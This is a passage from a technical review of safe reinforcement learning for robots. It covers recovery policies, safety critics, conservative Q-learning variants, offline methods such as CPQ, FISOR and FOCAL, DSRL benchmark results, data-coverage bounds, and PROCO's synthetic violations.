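When a violation did occur, the recovery policy was sometimes already in control and sometimes not. If it was in control, the critic had raised the alarm but the robot failed to escape. If it was not, the critic had just scored the fatal action as acceptable. Thananjeyan and colleagues report the share of violations that occurred with the recovery policy in control:

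| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Blocks | 95% | 98% |
| Blocks with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Physical robot, from images | 0% | not run |

The other two navigation tasks had almost no violations, and the published table and its caption disagree about them.

The critic may still be at fault when the percentage is high. If it detects the danger only once the block is already falling, the state is infeasible and no recovery policy can help, but the table still lists this as a recovery failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

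On the physical robot, the critic missed every violation. The threshold was 0.05 and the discount 0.55, so an action certain to cause a collision should have scored 0.55, eleven times the threshold. The discount therefore can't explain the misses. Imprecise cables may have caused some of the collisions by chance, but the most likely weak point is the critic, which had to judge risk from small camera images after training on 6,000 transitions. Some of its labels may also have been wrong, because they came from a trained classifier.

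Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the alarm could call a human supervisor instead where recovery is hard to learn. This would suit the basic block task, where the alarm preceded nearly every fall, but it would have prevented none of the collisions on the physical robot.

### Violations on demand and labels at every step

Recovery RL needs someone who can cause violations without doing serious harm. This is easy in a simulator and manageable with plastic obstacles. In an additional test on the surgical robot, the forbidden region was an invisible zone, so the robot could enter it without touching anything. For violations that are too dangerous to stage, such as collisions with pedestrians, the data has to come from simulation, near misses or records of real accidents.

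Recovery RL also needs labels after pretraining. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that it doesn't assume access to the true cost function, but its algorithm reads a label $c_t=C(s_t)$ after every step the robot takes. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) object to methods that assume access to a function that determines whether any given state is safe. Their example is SAVED rather than Recovery RL. In SAVED, an earlier method by some of the Recovery RL researchers, the user supplies such a function along with demonstrations.

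These statements are consistent because a function that accepts any state can label states the robot has never visited, including imagined ones, but Recovery RL needs labels only for states the robot has reached. When its model-based version plans ahead, the critic scores the imagined states. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues also relies on a yes-or-no failure signal from the environment, so its training requirements are much the same. In practice, both methods need a detector that flags each violation when it happens, for as long as the critic keeps learning.

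*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) removes the online phase, so its method needs no labels after the dataset is complete. The method trains a task policy, a recovery policy and a cost critic from a fixed mixture of expert and random behaviour. The recovery policy learns only from recordings that violate the constraint along the way but still reach the goal, since these can show how to return to safety.

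Across four simulated tasks with an obstacle, their method averaged a 73% success rate and a cost of 1.2, against a limit of 1.5. None of the four other methods averaged more than 65% success, and all had higher average costs. The result depended on the data mixture, though. In a pick-and-place task, the cost was 0.87 with expert data alone but 2.5, well over the limit, when nine tenths of the data was random.

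### A critic for a robot that has changed

A critic trained on one robot may be wrong after a motor fails. The constraint stays the same, for example that the robot's torso must not touch the floor, but different actions now lead to violations. To prepare for such changes, *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic on recordings from several versions of an environment, then adapts it with a small dataset from the new version.

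The preparation uses meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to retrain. Let $L_i(\phi)$ be the critic's error on the data from version $i$, and let $\alpha$ be the size of a training step. In simplified form, the learner looks for parameters $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\phi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\phi)\big)$$

The expression in brackets gives the critic's parameters after one training step on version $i$. The goal is therefore to find starting parameters from which one step on any version gives a good critic, even if the starting parameters themselves fit none of the versions well. In the next phase, the critic gets a few hundred updates on the small dataset from the new version. The agent then learns its task as in Recovery RL.

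Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated domains. In the two hardest, HalfCheetah and Ant, each version of a running robot had a different unpowered joint. MESA had clearly fewer violations there than either Recovery RL trained on the new data alone or a critic trained on all the recordings pooled. At best, it halved violations. In the navigation tasks, pooling worked almost as well, probably because the change in the environment barely altered which actions were safe.

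These counts exclude the violations made while collecting the small dataset. A random policy collected the data in the new environment, committing about 2,400 violations in 40,000 transitions for HalfCheetah and 11,200 violations for Ant. Luo and colleagues could cut the HalfCheetah dataset to a quarter of its size with little loss, but results got worse with an eighth. Even the quarter would contain about 600 violations if the proportion stayed the same. These violations are harmless in simulation, but an owner might not want to put a real robot with a dead joint through them.

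Luo and colleagues also expect the critic to be pessimistic at first, because the recordings consist largely of violations, and to become less so as it learns about the task policy. A pessimistic start would be useful, but their own figures don't support their reason for expecting one, since violations make up between 3.5% and 28% of the training transitions.

Anyone who implements MESA should also check which action goes into which dataset. The published pseudocode puts the proposed action in the critic's dataset and the executed action in the task policy's, which is the reverse of Recovery RL. This is probably a misprint, since following it would teach the critic that blocked actions are safe.

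### Recorded failures on real robots

By 2026, many robots first learned a policy by imitation and used reinforcement learning only to refine it. Recorded failures are easy to add to this process. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collect three sets of demonstrations: successful runs of the task, failures that would require a person to step in, and escapes from near-failures. Their method, FARL, learns the task policy from the successes and the recovery policy from the escapes.

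FARL's critic is a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state $z$, and predicts how an action will change it. The world model learns from the successes and the failures. An added output $\hat c$ predicts whether each step violates the constraint. To judge a proposed action, FARL lets the task policy continue in the model for $H$ steps and adds up the predicted violations:

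$$\sum_{i=0}^{H}\gamma^{\,i}\,\hat c(z_{t+i},a_{t+i})$$

The recovery policy takes over when this sum exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues call the sum a discounted probability of violation, but like a cost critic's estimate, it includes violations after the first. It excludes any violation more than $H$ steps ahead. They found that a short horizon was enough in their manipulation tasks.

The world model and the recovery policy then stay fixed while the task policy learns on the robot. FARL reverses Recovery RL's relabelling by training the task policy on the recovery action when the recovery policy intervenes. The task policy therefore learns to imitate that action, whereas in Recovery RL it learns only that its own proposal was unproductive.

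Li and colleagues prove that these corrections speed up learning, assuming that the recovery policy is very likely to find a safe action in any state, which rules out infeasible states. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% and improved task performance by 11.3% on average in tests on a robot arm that pushed fragile objects, dodged a moving obstacle and played a simple form of soccer.

A fixed critic can't correct its mistakes, so it helps to know when its estimate is unreliable. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, keep Recovery RL's equation for the critic and train on demonstrations of failure, but their network outputs four numbers for each state and action instead of one. The first, $m$, gives the risk once a standard function has squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. The others, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe the evidence behind it, and combine into a measure of uncertainty:

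$$\sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The uncertainty is large when $\nu$, the strength of the evidence, is small. Training penalizes a high $\nu$ on estimates that turn out to be wrong. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, so a low risk score is no longer enough for an unfamiliar action to be allowed.

This makes the recovery policy more important, because it now has to act in unfamiliar situations as well as dangerous ones. Shithil and Liu train it on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot away from imminent failure by remote control. To discover these movements itself, the robot would have to experiment where damage is most likely.

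In two simulated tasks and one real task, plugging in a USB connector, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based methods without the uncertainty check. However, SEVI requires more expert work, because someone has to demonstrate escapes as well as failures. On the real robot, the labels come from force limits, forbidden regions or human annotation.

### Failures inside a world model

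Some failures are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define with a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. Anyone can label an image of sweets spilled on the table as a failure. But if the robot has pulled the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill no matter what it does next, even though an image taken at that moment still looks harmless.

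Their filter first learns a world model from recordings of mixed quality, including successes, random movements and unsafe demonstrations. A classifier then learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. The classifier's output replaces the margin $l(s)$ in the reachability equation, so the expert only has to give yes-or-no labels instead of defining a distance to failure. The learner solves the equation inside the world model, where it can try any action without causing a real spill. This also produces a policy for avoiding failure, so nobody has to demonstrate recoveries.

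With this filter, a policy trained by imitation violated the constraint 63.6% less often. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements when they would have spilled the sweets. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In one simulation, they started each imagined run from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps to keep the model close to that data.

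*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows that a model trained without recorded failures can make badly wrong predictions about them. The training data contained no examples of a robot entering a forbidden region. When used to simulate driving into the region, the model predicted that the robot would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would treat driving into the region as a way to reach safety.

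Checking the filter against its own predictions may not reveal such an error, because the filter can be fully consistent with a model that is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the robot's next observation. The filter allows for a wider range of possible states when these prediction errors have been larger, and it acts on the worst state in that range.

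The latent state can also leave out something that matters for safety. A world model may predict what comes next well while discarding, say, the slight lean that distinguishes a stable block from one about to fall. If both blocks have the same latent state, the filter must block a safe action or allow a dangerous one. A classifier trained on the expert's labels after the world model is finished can't recover the lost detail. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares this use of the labels with two others, which are to help train the world model itself and to train a separate encoder that runs beside it.

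The expert can also specify the constraint after training. *AnySafe* (2025) trains its filter by treating any image in the training data as a possible failure. The user then supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, and a calibrated similarity threshold determines which other states also count as failures. One filter can therefore handle many constraints, but it still depends on a world model trained on enough examples of what each image shows.

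When real failures are too expensive or dangerous to record, researchers can try to generate them. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a method that alters successful demonstrations inside a generative world model to produce pairs of failures and corrections, and keeps only the corrections that are physically plausible. This avoids real accidents, but the world model has to predict failures correctly, and it may do that badly if it was trained without them.

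## Estimating risk for actions the data do not contain

Even a dataset with many staged violations leaves out most of the actions a robot could take. The critic still scores these actions, but the scores depend on how the network generalizes from the recorded data. Some scores overestimate the risk and others underestimate it. A policy trained on these scores will tend to choose actions whose risk is underestimated, because it favors actions that the critic rates as safe.

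### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the agent is in cell B of the corridor of cells H, A and B, with the edge X beyond B. It can't turn round, so it can only step forward or jump. Both actions take it over the edge, and both have a true risk of 0.8. The recordings show the agent stepping over the edge from B, but never jumping. The critic correctly estimates the risk of stepping at 0.8 but, without data on jumping, estimates that risk at 0.05.

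A policy that minimises risk then picks the jump. The target for walking from A to B uses the score of the next action, so it drops from $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ to $0.8\times0.05=0.04$. The filter blocks scores above 0.3, so it now lets the agent walk into B, where a fall is certain. The dataset contains the walk from A to B with the right next state, but the walk's score is still wrong because the Bellman equation passes on the error in the score of the jump, which the dataset does not contain.

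Smaller errors are similarly harmful when the policy can choose among many actions. Suppose ten unrecorded actions each have a true risk of 0.35, and the critic's error on each is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The critic is right on average, but the lowest of the ten scores is 0.25 unless all ten errors are positive, which happens about once in a thousand times. A policy that takes the lowest score therefore almost always chooses an action whose risk is underestimated, and the filter at 0.3 accepts it.

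Reward critics can also be wrong about actions the data do not contain, by overestimating their value. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy trained to maximise a critic's values drifts towards these overestimated actions. An offline learner can't correct the estimates, however long it trains. If it is trained to get high reward at low risk, it may favour an action whose reward is overestimated and whose risk is underestimated.

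As a precaution, Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher risk estimate, but this helps only where the two disagree. Two networks with the same design and training data may well make the same errors on actions the data do not contain.

### Reversing conservative Q-learning

A more deliberate remedy is pessimism, or training the critic to err towards overstating risk where data are thin. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this in Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) by adapting conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that lowers reward forecasts for actions the data don't support. They reverse the sign of the correction so that it raises risk forecasts for those actions.

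Write $\beta(a\mid s)$ for the behaviour policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the policy in training and $y$ for the usual Bellman target. The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The first part gets smaller when the critic lowers its scores for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the current policy would take. The second part is the ordinary squared error, which keeps recorded actions near their targets.

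The effect is easiest to work out in the tabular case, where the critic stores a separate number for every state and action. In a given state, the terms that contain $Q(s,a)$ are

$$\alpha\,(\beta-\pi)\,Q+\tfrac12\,\beta\,(Q-y)^2$$

The minimum is where the derivative is zero, so $\alpha(\beta-\pi)+\beta(Q-y)=0$, which gives

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose there are two actions and $\alpha=0.1$. The policy takes the first with probability 0.9, while the recordings contain it with probability 0.3. Its score rises by $0.1\times(3-1)=0.2$. The policy takes the second with probability 0.1, against 0.7 in the recordings, and its score falls by about 0.09. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the scores rise by about 0.17. This average can never be negative, because

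$$\sum_a \pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta}-1\right)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi-\beta)^2}{\beta}\ \ge 0$$

So CSC overstates risk on average under the policy, but it understates the risk of some actions. If the second action has a target of 0.35, the correction lowers its score to 0.26, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 lets it through. CSC understates risk for actions that are common in the data but that the policy seldom proposes. This is less dangerous than the reverse, because these actions rarely come up and the data can correct the rest of the error, but a filter can't safely treat every score as an upper limit on the risk.

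For an action that the dataset doesn't contain, $\beta=0$ and no squared error keeps the score down. The score would rise without limit while the policy kept choosing the action, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap scores at 1. In the corridor, the jump's score rises from 0.05 towards 1 until the policy prefers the recorded step. In B that step then has $\pi=\beta=1$, so its correction is zero, and the score for walking from A to B returns to 0.64.

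### CSC's bound and its results

CSC learns online. As the agent acts, it adds each step to its dataset, labelled as a failure or not, and updates the critic and the policy. The behaviour policy $\beta$ is therefore mostly a mixture of the agent's earlier policies. The ratio $\pi/\beta$ usually stays closer to 1 than it would with data collected by someone else, so the correction is milder.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each update gives a policy whose probability of failure in an episode is at most

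$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right)$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability that the user allows, and $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as data accumulate. $\Delta$ is how much pessimism inflates the estimated risk of changing the policy. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the policy change. In it, $\delta$ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

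If the overstatement is large enough, it cancels this fraction, and the failure probability stays below $\chi$. This is hard to achieve with the published settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$. The only general limit that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can give for $\epsilon_C$ is 2, which makes the fraction about 28. Dividing it by $1-\gamma$ adds about 2,800 to the bound, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Canceling the fraction would require a $\Delta$ of about 28, which is impossible when scores are capped at 1. The bound may still be informative if $\epsilon_C$ is much smaller than 2, but the exact value of $\epsilon_C$ depends on the new policy and isn't available before the update.

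The filter also departs from the theory. In theory, the agent redraws its action until the score is below a threshold, which CSC sets to $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the allowed failure rate $\chi$ and the recent one. For an allowed rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002, which is probably too small for a network to resolve. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the lowest-scoring one that passes, or the lowest-scoring overall if none passes. Read literally, this rule always selects the lowest of the 100 scores, so the threshold has no effect, and any action whose risk is underestimated is likely to be chosen.

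The experimental results are better than this analysis would suggest. In five simulated tasks, including pushing an upright block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling, CSC cut failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, while earning similar or higher reward. One of the methods it beat measured uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 critics. The results average four runs per task.

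Varying $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference. This may be because the correction is small when the data come from the agent's own recent policies, or because choosing the lowest score depends only on the ranking.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge "quite a few" failures even when the allowed rate was zero, and attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training. They add that the theoretical guarantee is violated during that period, because the agent has to act even if the critic rejects every action. An agent that starts with no recorded failures has to fail before its critic can learn from failures.

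A small offline dataset can give a safety critic its first examples of safe and unsafe transitions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that has to avoid traps, starting each method with 1,000 labeled transitions. Every method failed less often than it did without this data, and Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) had significantly fewer failures. The rest of the training was online, so the test doesn't show how well CSC's critic would do without later corrections.

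### Penalising only unfamiliar actions

With a fixed dataset, a correction that depends on $\pi/\beta$ can add 0.2 to an action's estimated risk because the policy has come to prefer it, even if the action is well represented in the data. Xu and colleagues therefore reject a plain reversal of conservative Q-learning for offline use. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), their method, raises the predicted cost only for actions that look unlike those in the dataset.

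To find these actions, CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short random code, given the state, and reconstructs the action from the code. Familiar actions get codes close to a standard bell curve. If the code for an action departs from this distribution by more than a set amount, CPQ treats the action as out of distribution. The cost critic then minimises

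$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

where $\nu$ produces the unfamiliar actions among those the policy proposes and $y_c$ is the target for cumulative cost. The learner stops increasing $\alpha$ once the forecasts for these actions exceed 1.5 times the cost limit $l$.

The inflated forecasts spill over to familiar actions nearby. In preliminary experiments, a policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty on this distorted critic did poorly. Xu and colleagues therefore use the critic only to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and change the target for the reward critic to

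$$y_r=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a')\le l\big]\,Q_r(s',a')$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a next action over the limit contributes no future reward.

Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards can't be negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. In the block-lifting task, every step before success gives a reward of −1, so a safe action might have a value of −15, and replacing a dangerous action's value with 0 would make it look better than the safe one. Anyone using CPQ on this task would first have to shift the rewards so that none are negative.

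A simpler alternative is to give the policy a cost limit and keep it close to the behaviour policy. Xu and colleagues argue that these requirements can conflict. If half of the recorded behaviour is unsafe, a policy that matches it is unsafe too. Removing the unsafe trajectories resolves the conflict but may remove the most rewarding behaviour. For example, a run that ends in a collision may contain an efficient approach to the goal, which a learner could combine with the end of a safer run.

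### Sorting states by whether escape is possible

CPQ still limits average cost, while FISOR (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is designed to prevent all violations in states from which the agent can avoid them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds on FISOR with a method called FOCAL.

Both methods learn a reachability value of the kind described earlier, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means a violation lies ahead. Recorded costs supply the margin: $h(s)=-1$ if a state has no cost and $h(s)=25$ if it has any. The target for an action is

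$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

Here $V_h(s')$ should be the value of the safest action in the next state. Taking the minimum over every possible action would lead to errors like the one about the jump. The learner instead fits $V_h$ only to recorded actions, using a squared error that is weighted nine times as heavily when $V_h$ is above an action's value as when it is below. $V_h$ therefore settles near the lower end of those actions' values, an estimate called a lower expectile.

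This avoids scoring unrecorded actions, but the result still depends on the mix of safe and dangerous actions in the data. Suppose that in some state every recorded action leads either to lasting safety, with a value of −1, or to a violation at the next step, with a value just under 25. Even with a perfect fit, $V_h$ turns positive once more than about 27% of the actions lead to a violation. The learner then classifies the state as infeasible, although the data contain a safe action.

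FOCAL also discards the safe actions recorded in such a state, because it treats a safe action there as a contradiction between its two estimates. These contradictions made up less than 5% of the transitions in the one task where Keswani and colleagues counted them. The share could be larger in a dataset where an expert repeatedly drove the robot into obstacles.

In states it classifies as feasible, FOCAL trains the policy to increase reward, and in infeasible states it trains the policy to reduce the predicted violation. Both objectives penalize moving away from the recorded action. FISOR divides states the same way, but its policy imitates recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{\hat A/\tau}$, where $\hat A$ is the action's estimated advantage and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. Overestimating the advantage by $3\tau$ therefore multiplies an action's weight by about 20, though implementations limit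 the weights. FOCAL follows the slope of the critic instead, so errors affect the policy update in proportion to their size.

To choose an action, FOCAL generates 16 candidates and takes the most rewarding one that the critic classifies as feasible. If the critic classifies none as feasible, FOCAL takes the least hazardous candidate. Near the boundary of the feasible region, it narrows the spread of candidates so that they stay closer to the most typical recorded behaviour. In a task where a car drives to a goal past hazards, the cost was 0.80 times the limit with this adjustment and 1.36 to 1.63 times the limit with any fixed spread.

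Keswani and colleagues tested between 1 and 64 candidates in five tasks and found no sign that choosing among more candidates exposed more underestimates of risk. Cost stayed below the limit in all five tasks, probably because every candidate came from a model of the recorded actions.

Even so, the critic often failed to predict violations. In three tasks with violations, it classified the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before a violation. This range somewhat overstates the critic's errors, since a step counts as unsafe if a violation occurs at any later time in the episode, even if the policy could still have avoided it. Across these tasks and two others without violations, the critic also classified between 9% and 32% of safe steps as infeasible. Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states.

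### Leaving out the cost critic

Some methods avoid the errors of a cost critic by not training one. The simplest imitates only the recorded trajectories that met the cost limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns from all the recorded trajectories. It is a sequence model, the type of network used for text, and it predicts the next action from the recent history, a target reward and a target cost. The user sets a low target cost to get cautious behaviour.

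CDT never uses its forecast for one action as a training target for another, so a mistake like the one about the jump can't spread backwards through the data. But the user can still request something the data do not contain, such as a very high reward at a very low cost, and the network will return an action. Liu and colleagues found that CDT struggles in complex tasks with a lot of randomness. A likely reason is that a reckless run that happened to avoid every hazard has a low recorded cost, so the model learns its actions as an example of caution.

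### Scores on the DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), to compare such methods on the same data. It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. In some tasks, robots avoid hazards or keep to speed limits, and in others, cars drive through traffic. They filtered out near-duplicates so that the trajectories span a wide range of rewards and costs.

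A method's normalised reward is 0 if it matches the worst recorded trajectory and 1 if it matches the best. Normalised cost is the total cost of an episode divided by the limit, and a policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1. Because the limit allows some cost per episode, a policy can meet it while violating the constraint in every episode.

In Liu and colleagues' results for 23 tasks, CPQ exceeded the cost limit in 12 and CDT in 10. A policy that imitated only the safe trajectories exceeded it in 4, but received less reward than CDT in most tasks. CPQ's cost was more than 12 times the limit in one task where a car has to press buttons. In the driving tasks, CPQ had almost no cost but received less reward than the worst recorded trajectory.

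Keswani and colleagues ran a newer comparison on 26 DSRL tasks. It includes LSPC, the method of Koirala and colleagues. It also includes BCQ-Lag, which stays close to recorded actions and adds a Lagrangian penalty, and COptiDICE, which reweights the recorded transitions to resemble those of a policy within the limit.

| Method | Tasks over the limit (of 26) | Reward: robot navigation and speed | Reward: running and circling | Reward: driving |
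| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of all data | 26 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| BCQ-Lag | 25 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CDT | 16 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| CPQ | 14 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| LSPC | 11 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FISOR | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 0 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues averaged over three cost limits per task, while Keswani and colleagues used one limit per task, 10 for the first group and 5 for the others. The newer comparison also comes from the team that developed FOCAL, and it leaves out imitation of safe trajectories, which did well in the older one.

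The zeros also don't mean that every trained policy was safe, because each result averages three training runs. In one car task, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if at least one run exceeded the limit. The same is true of FISOR in a walking task, with an average cost of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.59.

How much reward methods give up to stay safe varies widely between tasks. With a swimming robot, LSPC earned 0.62 and stayed within the limit, while FOCAL earned 0.13 and FISOR −0.04. On a medium-difficulty road with sparse traffic, LSPC earned 0.94 within the limit, against 0.64 for FOCAL and 0.42 for FISOR. But with a hopping robot, FOCAL earned 0.83 without violating the safety constraint, a higher reward than any other method, safe or unsafe.

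Some of the lost reward comes from a stricter safety target. FISOR and FOCAL are designed to avoid as many violations as possible, whereas the benchmark permits an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode. A method that leaves this allowance unused gives up reward even if its critic is perfect. The table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the stricter target and how much from pessimism about unrecorded actions.

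### How much the data have to cover

Theorists measure coverage by comparing where a policy goes with what the dataset contains. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the dataset that the pair makes up. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

The coefficient $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data. It is infinite if the policy uses a pair that the dataset lacks. The critic's average error under the policy is at most $C_\pi$ times its average error on the data, so if $C_\pi=20$, a critic with an average error of 0.01 on the data could have an average error as high as 0.2 under the policy.

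Full coverage means that $C_\pi$ is finite for every policy, which is rarely realistic. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier offline method for assuming that the people or programs collecting the data explored enough. Partial coverage requires a finite $C_\pi$ only for one policy worth learning, such as a safe policy that completes the task. Pessimism is meant to make this weaker condition sufficient by steering the learner away from anything missing from the data. In the corridor, recordings of an agent that always turns back in A cover that behaviour, even if no agent has ever jumped in B.

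A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how coverage affects the amount of data needed. Consider the probability that one particular action in one particular state causes a violation at the next step. To estimate it to within $e$, with a probability of error of at most $\omega$, it is enough to have

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\omega)}{2e^2}$$

recorded outcomes of that action in that state. For an accuracy of 0.05 and a 5% probability of error, $m$ is 738. If the policy spends 1% of its time on the pair and $C_\pi=1$, the dataset needs about 74,000 transitions to contain that many on average. With $C_\pi=20$, it could need nearly 1.5 million.

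The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, that exactly the same state and action recur, and that only the next step matters. Longer forecasts need more data. Neural networks can learn from far less, such as the 6,000 to 20,000 transitions in most of the Recovery RL datasets, because they generalize across similar states and actions. The inequality doesn't account for the errors this generalization introduces.

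Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a related result for online learning. If the allowed failure rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ over successive updates $t$, the total number of violations while the agent collects $T$ transitions grows no faster than $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Collecting four times as much experience therefore doubles the bound on violations. The proof requires finite numbers of states and actions. It also requires enough pessimism to cancel the effect of policy changes, and the published settings may not provide that much.

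Results from experiments with less data are more encouraging than the worst case. Keswani and colleagues trained FISOR and FOCAL on a quarter of the trajectories in four tasks, and both stayed within the cost limit, though sometimes by a smaller margin. FISOR's cost rose from 0.03 to 0.67 in one running task, and FOCAL's from 0 to 0.53 for a circling drone.

They then kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost in three speed-limited tasks. FOCAL still had no violations, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 with a four-legged robot and from 0.83 to 0.27 with a hopping one, and hardly changed with a third. The reduced datasets still contained many violations, with an average cost of more than 10 per trajectory, because fewer than 3% of the original trajectories had none.

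A dataset can satisfy partial coverage without containing any violations. If a safe policy collected all the data, then $C_\pi=1$ for that policy, the best possible value. A critic trained on this data can correctly predict no risk for everything the policy did, but it has no example of an action that leads to harm. PROCO addresses this problem for datasets with few or no violations.

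## Datasets with few or no violations

Recovery RL's scripts were written to cause violations, but most experts try to avoid them. A careful driver can record a thousand hours without hitting anything, so every constraint label is 0 and a critic can fit the data by returning 0 everywhere. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions only partly solves this, because some familiar actions may be dangerous too.

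### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is heading straight for a barrier and can brake but not steer. The constraint is that it must not touch the barrier. With a maximum deceleration $b$, a car at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If $b$ is 8 m/s² and the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), that distance is 25 metres. The car can stop with 5 metres to spare if the barrier is 30 metres away, but if it is only 20 metres away, the car hits it 1.4 seconds later at about 9 m/s, even when braking as hard as it can.

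A car 20 metres from a barrier can stop if it is doing 17 m/s but not if it is doing 19 m/s. The state at 19 m/s is therefore infeasible, yet both states are labelled 0.

A complete recording would show the difference, because a run that enters an infeasible state must end in a violation. A dataset without violations can contain such states only if the run was cut short. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in robotics. Someone steps in when a fast-moving robot is about to hit an obstacle, so the recording ends in a state that is still safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

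### How PROCO supplies the missing violations

PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, first uses a large language model to turn a written description of the constraint into a binary cost function, written as a short piece of code. The prompt includes the meaning of each sensor reading and an instruction to make the function slightly too strict, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.

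PROCO then checks the function against recorded data. The function has to flag every one of up to 100 recorded violations, and between 10% and 30% of the safe states. If the function fails, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first function flagged states within 0.3 metres of hazards or 0.45 metres of pillars, which included only 2% of the safe states. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

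In a walking task with a speed limit, a function with a 5% margin below the limit caught 98 of the 100 recorded violations, and one with a 10% margin caught 99. The language model then widened the margin to 15%. The rule was correct, but the sensors report only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot can exceed the limit during the step.

PROCO also needs a dynamics model, so it trains seven networks on the dataset to predict the next state and keeps the five that do best on held-out data. From a recorded state, the current policy picks an action, PROCO adds a little random noise, and each of the five networks predicts the next state. PROCO keeps the step as a synthetic violation if the cost function flags any of the five predictions, and discards it otherwise.

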